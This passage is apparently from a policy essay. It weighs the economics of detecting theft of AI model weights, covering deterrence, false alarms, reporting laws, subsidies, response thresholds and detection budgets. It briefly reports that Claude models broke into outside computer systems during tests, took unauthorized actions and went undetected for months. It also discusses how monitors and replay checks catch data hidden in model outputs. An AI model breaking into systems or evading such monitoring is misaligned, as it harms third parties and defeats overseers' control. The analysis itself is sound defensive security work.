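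Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, as does detecting more attacks without making the attackers harder to identify. However, detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken deterrence. In an invented example of how this could happen, a government retaliates when it is at least 75% sure which country is responsible. Twenty alarms point to the same country, which caused 16 of them, so the government is 80% sure about each and retaliates. A more sensitive detector then adds ten alarms that look the same, of which the country caused four. The government can now be only 67% sure about any of the thirty, so it stops retaliating, even for attacks it would have punished before.

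The paper also finds that insisting on too much certainty can weaken deterrence. The defender does better by committing in advance to a retaliation plan, but the plan shouldn't call for more retaliation after every signal. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the same three economists recommend strong retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't. Most weight-theft alarms would call for restraint, since a traffic monitor can show that data left but not who received it.

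### What false alarms do to other people

A mistaken response can hurt people who had no say in it. Officials who believed a false alarm might expel diplomats or launch a cyberattack, and the accused state might retaliate. After an alarm from the original detector, the probability of theft is 53%. If a particular state carries out 60% of thefts, the chance that it stole the weights is 32%, so publicly blaming it would be wrong about two times in three.

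Attackers can also leave misleading clues on purpose. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach* describes a hypothetical theft of fighter-jet plans that seems to originate in China, and points out that other attackers can easily create that impression. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes similar doubts about the real attacks known as Titan Rain. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but rogue civilians or another country might have been responsible. An intruder who knows how a developer responds to alarms could even trigger them deliberately to make the developer disrupt its own business.

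Employees face the same risk on a smaller scale. Suppose an alarm points to one engineer's account, and half of the thefts that look like this involve a stolen password. The chance that the engineer is guilty is then about 26%. That would justify suspending the account but not firing the engineer.

Shutdowns also affect customers. In the earlier example, disconnecting a data centre for a few hours cost the developer $2 million. If it also cost customers $10 million and the developer counted their losses as its own, the developer could justify only about two false alarms a year instead of twelve.

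These harms reduce a detector's value to society without necessarily reducing its value to the developer. The original detector raises a false alarm in 4.5% of years, so $172 million of harm to outsiders per false alarm would cancel its value of $7.75 million a year. At $300 million per false alarm, society would lose $5.75 million a year from a detector that was still profitable for the developer. A developer that took outsiders' losses into account would ignore the alarm. The detector would then have no value but would do no harm, as long as nobody leaked the alarm and no law required a response.

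### Laws that reward not looking

A duty to report theft can make a developer prefer not to look for it. The original detector raises an alarm in 9.5% of years. Suppose each alarm leads to an inquiry that finds enough evidence to trigger the duty, and each report costs the developer $100 million in lost customers, lawsuits and embarrassment. Reporting would then cost an expected $9.5 million a year, more than the $7.75 million the detector saves, so a developer that cared only about its own profits would refuse the detector even if it were free.

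Rules that take effect when a developer learns certain facts, such as New York's, do little about a developer that never collects those facts. The problem is worse for the thefts that matter most to outsiders, because a state that keeps its stolen copy private may never reveal the theft.

One response is to require monitoring by law, so that developers can't avoid bad news by switching off their logs. But if the law just required a detector, a reluctant developer could set the alarm's threshold so high that it hardly ever sounded. A useful law would specify things an outsider can check, such as how long the developer keeps its logs, whether an intruder could alter them, and how many staged thefts the detector catches. Staged thefts would also show whether the detection rate was likely to be above the critical rate for employees and criminals.

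Confidential reporting makes looking for theft less costly. If a report that stayed within government cost the developer $10 million instead of $100 million, the expected cost would fall to $950,000 a year, and the detector would be worth $6.8 million to the developer. Confidentiality also gives officials time to check an alarm before anyone accuses a foreign state. But customers and possible victims may not learn that they need to protect themselves. An agency could reduce this problem by passing on technical details, such as the address of a suspicious server, without naming the developer.

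Protecting employees who report makes it harder for executives to hide an alarm, since an engineer who saw it could go to the authorities. California's SB 53 protects some employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, though a silent theft might not clearly qualify. Protecting these employees without requiring monitoring could backfire, because a developer has more reason not to create a record of an alarm if hiding it is likely to fail.

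### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer explained why the value of information to its owner can differ from its value to society. He imagined a community where each person holds claims to 200 units of next year's corn if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. People can trade these claims but can't grow more corn. Someone who secretly learns that conditions will be good can sell their bad-weather claims, which will turn out to be worthless, and buy more good-weather claims, ending up with about 333 units. If everybody learned the same thing, prices would adjust and everybody would still have 200, so the community should pay nothing for the forecast.

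Hirshleifer then let people invest some of this year's corn in a crop suited to one kind of weather. A public forecast has social value in this case, because everyone can plant the right crop. A secret forecast doesn't lead even its owner to plant the right crop, because claims on the other crop still sell for more, although they will prove worthless.

News of a theft can be valuable because it lets someone profit at another's expense or because it helps prevent damage. An executive who sold shares after an alarm but before the public heard about it would gain only what the buyers lost. If the same news led a hospital to repair its computers or another developer to close the route the thief had used, it would prevent damage.

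Deterrence can also shift losses from one company to another. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu model only one firm, but they cite Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2006), who found that attackers able to compare targets put more effort into the weakly defended ones. A detector that sends a thief to a competitor with a similar model may greatly benefit its owner with almost no benefit to society.

More often, a developer probably gets too little of the benefit. It pays for the detector and bears the embarrassment, while governments, other developers and possible victims receive much of the value of the warning. Suppose a detector costs $10 million a year, including the expected cost of bad publicity:

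| Value to developer | Value to everyone else | Developer buys it? | Worth its cost to society? | Case for intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12m | $20m | Yes | Yes | None |
| $3m | $20m | No | Yes | Subsidise or require it |
| $3m | $4m | No | No | None |
| $12m | −$5m | Yes | No | Make the developer pay for the harm |

In the second row, a subsidy of $7 million a year would persuade the developer. A subsidy that covered only the equipment might fail, because the $10 million also includes the harm from embarrassment. The government should also make the payment conditional on sharing warnings, since most of the $20 million depends on other people hearing about the theft in time to act.

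A subsidy suits smaller developers that couldn't afford the detector, and cases where officials don't know which developers would benefit. A legal requirement suits large companies that can pay for a detector but would rather not know whether their weights were stolen. If it applied to all leading developers, it would also leave thieves fewer weakly defended targets, at least within the country. But if officials can't measure how well detectors work, a requirement may lead companies to buy noisy ones. A requirement also makes little sense for a developer whose model is no better than those anyone can download, since a warning about its theft would help almost nobody.

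## How much spending on detection would these responses justify?

A developer pays for a detector once but can use its alarms for several decisions. If the responses are independent, meaning that the cost of each and the loss it averts don't depend on what else the developer does, the developer can add up the detector's value for each response.

The table does this for four responses, using a new set of invented round figures. It assumes the 10% prior, assumes that alarms come in time, and counts losses to outsiders as the developer's own. The quieter detector has the same 50% detection rate as the original but a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 5%.

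| Response | Cost | Loss averted if theft occurred | Action threshold | Original detector, per year | Quieter detector, per year | Perfect information, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify a government | $1m | $15m | 6.7% | $0.16m | $0.19m | $0.9m |
| Alter safeguards | $50m | $250m | 20% | $7.75m | $9.55m | $20m |
| Act on a revised view of rivals | $100m | $400m | 25% | $10.5m | $14.1m | $30m |
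| Slow development | $2,000m | $3,000m | 67% | $0 | $32m | $100m |
| Total | | | | $18.4m | $55.8m | $150.9m |

Notifying is the only response worth taking on the prior alone, with a gain of $0.5m a year. The original detector raises the gain to about $0.66m because the developer no longer has to notify in years when the detector raises no alarm. The table lists the difference, $0.16m. On the prior alone, the developer would wait rather than take any of the other three responses.

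Leaving deterrence aside, the developer could justify paying up to $18.4m a year for the original detector and up to $55.8m for the quieter one.

### Why slowing development supplies most of the increase

The quieter detector is worth $37.4 million a year more than the original, and $32 million of that comes from slowing development after its alarms. An alarm from the original detector raises the probability of theft to only 53%, which is too low to justify a slowdown. Over 1,000 years, a developer that slowed down after every alarm anyway would gain $1 billion in each of 50 real cases and waste $2 billion in each of 45 false ones, a net loss of $40 billion. The quieter detector raises only nine false alarms in that time, so each alarm raises the probability of theft to 85%. Slowing down after every alarm then gains $50 billion and wastes $18 billion, a net gain of $32 billion, or $32 million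 a year.

Each percentage point the developer cuts from its detector's false-alarm rate is worth $1.4m a year while the rate is above about 2.8%, and $19.4m a year once it is below that. But a developer relying only on its detector's record would need 107 years without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.8%.

The developer could get much of the same benefit by keeping the original detector and investigating each alarm before slowing down. If the inquiry described earlier confirms an alarm, theft is 93% likely. Slowing down only after confirmed alarms is worth $25.5m a year before the cost of the inquiries, which brings the total to $43.9m. Neither the detector nor a yearly inquiry could justify a slowdown by itself. After a positive result from the inquiry alone, theft would be only 57% likely. If the inquiry wrongly confirmed 20% of false alarms instead of 5%, the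 $25.5m would fall to $12m.

### How the total changes with the assumptions

The original detector's value for the $50 million response peaks at a prior of 20%. The total for all four responses keeps rising past 20% because one of them, slowing development, has a very high threshold.

| Prior | Original detector | Quieter detector | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.02m | $1.1m | $15.1m |
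| 5% | $5.7m | $17.4m | $75.7m |
| 10% | $18.4m | $55.8m | $150.9m |
| 20% | $64m | $132.8m | $300.8m |
| 30% | $104.8m | $165m | $405.7m |

An executive who puts the prior probability of theft at 30% should be willing to pay about 5,000 times as much for the original detector as one who puts it at 1%. Part of the difference comes from slowing development, a response the original detector can justify only if the prior is above about 17%.

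The detection rate matters less than the false-alarm rate. These are the totals at the 10% prior:

| Detection rate | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $3.7m |
| 20% | $3.3m | $10.7m |
| 50% | $18.4m | $55.8m |
| 80% | $33.8m | $101.3m |
| 90% | $39m | $116.4m |

Raising the original detector's detection rate from 50% to 90% would gain the developer $20.6m a year, little more than half the gain from cutting its false alarm rate to 1%. Even with a 90% detection rate, the probability of theft after an alarm would be only 67%, the point at which slowing development breaks even.

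The low detection rates in the table may be the realistic ones. The Office of Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic about tests in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems. According to the letter, the earliest incident, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months, and nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The incidents are a reason to doubt a 50% detection rate that nobody has measured, although they were not weight thefts and a developer may watch its weights more closely than its tests.

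### When one response decides the budget

The least certain figure in the first table is also the largest, the $3 billion that slowing development would avert. Changing only that figure gives these totals:

| Loss averted by slowing | Action threshold | Original detector | Quieter detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | 100% | $18.4m | $23.8m |
| $3bn | 67% | $18.4m | $55.8m |
| $5bn | 40% | $78.4m | $155.8m |
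| $10bn | 20% | $328.4m | $405.8m |
| $20bn | 10% | $828.4m | $905.8m |
| $40bn | 5% | $18.4m | $23.8m |

If slowing down averted $10 billion in losses, it would account for 94% of the original detector's value, and the other three responses would hardly affect the budget. If it averted $40 billion, the developer should slow down every year whether or not the alarm sounds, so the detector's value would again come only from the other three. A security team that asks for $300m is therefore asking the board to accept one guess about how much a slowdown would avert. The team would be more honest if it presented two budgets, one that includes the slowdown and one that doesn't.

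The board should also ask whether the company would slow down after an alarm. Suppose there is only a 25% chance that executives would approve the slowdown, and that otherwise they would do nothing. The value the quieter detector gains from the slowdown then falls from $32m to $8m, and its total value falls to $31.8m. If the quieter detector cost $40m a year, the developer should buy it only if the chance of approval was at least about 50%.

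If executives abandoned three out of four slowdowns early, after each had cost $500m and averted nothing, the developer would lose about $14m a year by slowing after alarms. It should then leave the slowdown out when setting the detection budget.

There is some reason to doubt that companies would carry out costly responses. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the newsletter AI Lab Watch argued that companies were likely to abandon costly security plans and that all of their safety policies explicitly allowed this. OpenAI and Anthropic did both pause some work in 2026, but after incidents they were certain had happened.

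A company's promise to respond is more credible if the response is automatic. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and trigger a pause if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. A company is unlikely to automate an entire $2 billion slowdown, but it could automate the first few days while people investigate.

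### When responses avert the same harm

The totals so far are too high if two responses avert the same loss. For example, new safeguards and a revised plan for competing with rivals might protect the same customers. Suppose together they avert $500m instead of $650m. The original detector catches a theft in one year out of 20, so the $150m overlap reduces its value by $7.5m a year. The total for all four responses then falls from $18.4m to $10.9m.

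To avoid double counting, the developer can estimate what each response adds to the others. Once it has acted on its revised view of rivals, new safeguards costing $50m avert only another $100m in losses. The probability of theft needed to justify them therefore rises from 20% to 50%, which an alarm from the original detector barely meets.

The developer has to compare whole combinations of responses, because adding them one at a time can lead to the wrong combination, depending on the order. Suppose slowing development would avert everything that the safeguards and the revised plan would avert. If the developer has already paid for those two, slowing development averts only another $2.35 billion for its $2 billion cost, and an alarm from the quieter detector doesn't quite justify it. But slowing development alone is worth $32m a year, compared with $23.7m for the other two together, so the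 best plan is to slow down and skip the other two. Together with notification, the quieter detector would then be worth $32.2m a year instead of $55.8m.

### Acting as though theft had happened

A developer could also skip the detector and respond every year as though somebody had stolen its weights, so that no theft would go without a response. At the 10% prior, making all four responses every year would cost $2,151m a year and avert an average of $366.5m in losses.

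Notifying a government every year, whether or not theft is detected, captures most of the benefit of notification, provided that a notice without details is still useful. Acting every year also makes sense for any other response whose threshold is below the prior probability of theft. At a 50% prior, the developer should notify, alter safeguards and act on its revised view of rivals every year, for an average gain of $181.5m. The original detector would add nothing to these three responses, because the probability of theft would still be 34% after a year without an alert, which is high enough to justify all of them.

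Precautions that last are also good candidates for adopting without waiting for a detector. If the $50m safeguards stayed useful for five years, they would cost $10m a year and avert $250m in any year with a theft. They would be worth buying if the annual chance of theft were above 4%, so the developer should install them now and shouldn't count them as a reason to buy a detector.

Slowing development every year would not be worth the cost, since it would take $2 billion a year to avert an average of $300 million in losses. Slowing down only in years when the quieter detector raises no alarm wouldn't be worth it either. Over 1,000 years, there would be 941 such years, and slowing down in all of them would cost $1.88 trillion to avert $150 billion in losses. A company that slowed down every year would also fall behind rivals that had stolen nothing.

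People also disagree about whether prevention is worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage argues that protecting AI systems from skilled state attackers is sometimes worth the effort, and that model weights are a good thing to protect, but calls it reasonable to think that such protection would slow research too much. A detector is most attractive if protection would slow research that much, because the developer can save its most disruptive measures for years when the detector raises an alarm.

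### What detection costs

No developer appears to have published what it spends on detecting weight theft. RAND wrote in 2024 that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would require investment "well beyond" what companies seemed likely to make. In its later work on algorithmic secrets, RAND leaves the cost-benefit analysis to each organisation. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that many of its goals, which include preventing the theft of its models, will need large company-wide efforts.

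The closest public figure for staff spending is a headcount. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, they would cost $75m, more than the quieter detector is worth. But most of them probably do other work, since detecting weight theft is a small part of what those teams cover. The $18.4m would pay for about 37 such engineers if spent on nothing else.

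Staff costs may also be falling. Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* quotes the co-founder of a small AI company who once thought continuous security monitoring was too expensive but now thinks it is worthwhile.

Storing logs is cheap. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day could keep three copies of a full year's output for about $260,000 a year, assuming storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month. Reading the logs costs more. Checking the 10,000 harmless transfers that the earlier traffic monitor flagged would cost $2m a year if each took an hour, at $200 an hour.

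The computing cost of replaying answers depends on how many the developer checks. Rinberg's team describes the additional cost as minimal but gives no dollar figure. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on generating answers, and replaying an answer costs a quarter as much as generating it. Replaying every answer would cost $1.25 billion a year, replaying one in 100 would cost $12.5m, and replaying one in 1,000 would cost $1.25m.

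A small sample is enough on a busy service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* assumes traffic of about 500 million messages a day. If 1% of them contained hidden data, checking 0.02% of the day's messages would have a 99% chance of including at least 1,000 that did. If the replay test catches 10% of all thefts and has a 1% yearly false-alarm rate, as assumed earlier, it is worth $3.7m a year across the four responses, which is enough to justify replaying one answer in 1,000 but not one in 100.

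In the most demanding version, the developer pays for computing and also for building a second set of systems to run the model for checking. The paper suggests checking against a copy of the code from before the intruder arrived, which would be cheaper. The replay also finds ordinary bugs, so the team that keeps the service running could reasonably pay part of the bill.

An investigation can be far larger than the incident behind it. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic audited its cybersecurity testing in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its own breach. Anthropic had run 141,006 evaluations, and Claude had attacked real systems in only a handful. Such an audit would cost $28m if a person spent an hour on every run at $200 an hour, or $282,000 if software first narrowed the search to one run in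 100.

Slower research could cost more than everything else combined. AI Lab Watch expects SL5 security to be very expensive, mostly because it would slow development, but this is an impression from conversations with security specialists, without figures. Thiergart and colleagues recognise the problem and ask for "productivity-optimised" security standards. Monitoring should slow researchers less than locking them out would, as long as it doesn't interrupt them. But if each false alarm stopped a training run for eight hours at $100,000 an hour, 23 false alarms a year would use up the original detector's entire $18.4m.

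A modest programme might cost this much, using invented prices throughout:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 15 engineers at $500,000 each | $7.5m |
| Log storage | Three copies of a year's text | $0.26m |
| Verification computing | One answer in 1,000 replayed | $1.25m |
| Investigation | A $5m inquiry after each alarm | $0.48m |
| Slower research | A loss of 0.05% on a $10bn research budget | $5m |
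| Total | | $14.5m |

The original detector is worth buying because it costs $14.5m, which is $3.9m less than its value. If research slowed by 0.1% instead of 0.05%, the programme would cost $19.5m and the developer should refuse it. The developer should also refuse it if the detector caught only 20% of thefts, because its value would then be $3.3m.

### Why the 37% limit doesn't apply

Security managers have a well-known rule for limiting their budgets, which is to spend no more than 37% of the expected loss. It comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, a firm faces an attack with probability t, and a successful attack costs it λ. They combine the two as L = tλ. An attack succeeds with probability v if the firm adds no security, so the expected loss is vL. If the firm spends z on security, the probability of success falls to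 S(z, v), and the firm chooses z to maximise

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

At the best level of spending, the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, a successful attack would cost the firm $400,000, and every attack succeeds unless the firm improves its security. Spending $100,000 halves the chance of success, which saves $200,000. Any further dollar would save less than a dollar, so the firm should spend $100,000, or 25% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas for how security spending reduces the chance of a successful attack. In both, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

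Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for other formulas. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it doesn't. It supposes that spending an amount b would make the firm completely secure, and that spending a smaller amount z would leave an attack with a v(1 − z/b)ᵏ chance of success. The best spending can then reach 44% of the expected loss when k is 3, and it approaches 50% as k falls towards 2. A slightly modified formula that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions gives the same result. If k can fall towards 1, which requires relaxing one technical condition, the limit approaches 100%. Each dollar then reduces the expected loss by almost as much as the one before, so the firm has little reason to stop early.

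Even where the 37% limit holds, it applies to spending that makes a breach less likely. A detector mostly reduces the harm after a breach, and only if the developer responds. If theft would cost $10 billion, a 10% prior probability of theft gives an expected loss of $1 billion and a spending limit of about $368m. But the four responses could avert at most $3.7 billion of the $10 billion, and even perfect information would be worth only $150.9m. A developer that used the 37% limit as its detection budget could therefore spend more than twice what any detector was worth.

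The limit can also be too low. The earlier alarm that disconnects a data centre, at a cost of $2m, averts $500m if a theft is in progress. The expected loss is $50m, so the limit would be about $18.4m, which matches the original detector's total only by coincidence. With one false alarm a year, that detector is worth $22.9m, so the developer should buy it at a fixed price of $20m, even though that exceeds the limit. Gordon and Loeb's limit assumes that a firm can buy security in any amount and that the first dollar helps most. But a detector often comes at a fixed price, and a weak one may be worth nothing.

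Their model also holds the threat fixed, although thieves may react to monitoring. It excludes catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets because it assumes a risk-neutral firm, and a firm facing such losses wouldn't be risk-neutral. It doesn't count losses to outsiders either. A RAND study of security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care found that regulators and industry groups introduced the rules because they believed market forces alone wouldn't produce adequate safeguards.

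The value of perfect information is a better limit on detection spending. As explained earlier, the original detector can be worth at most 45% of that value, or about $68m a year for the four responses. The detector's actual value of $18.4m is far lower, mainly because its alarms are too weak to justify slowing development.
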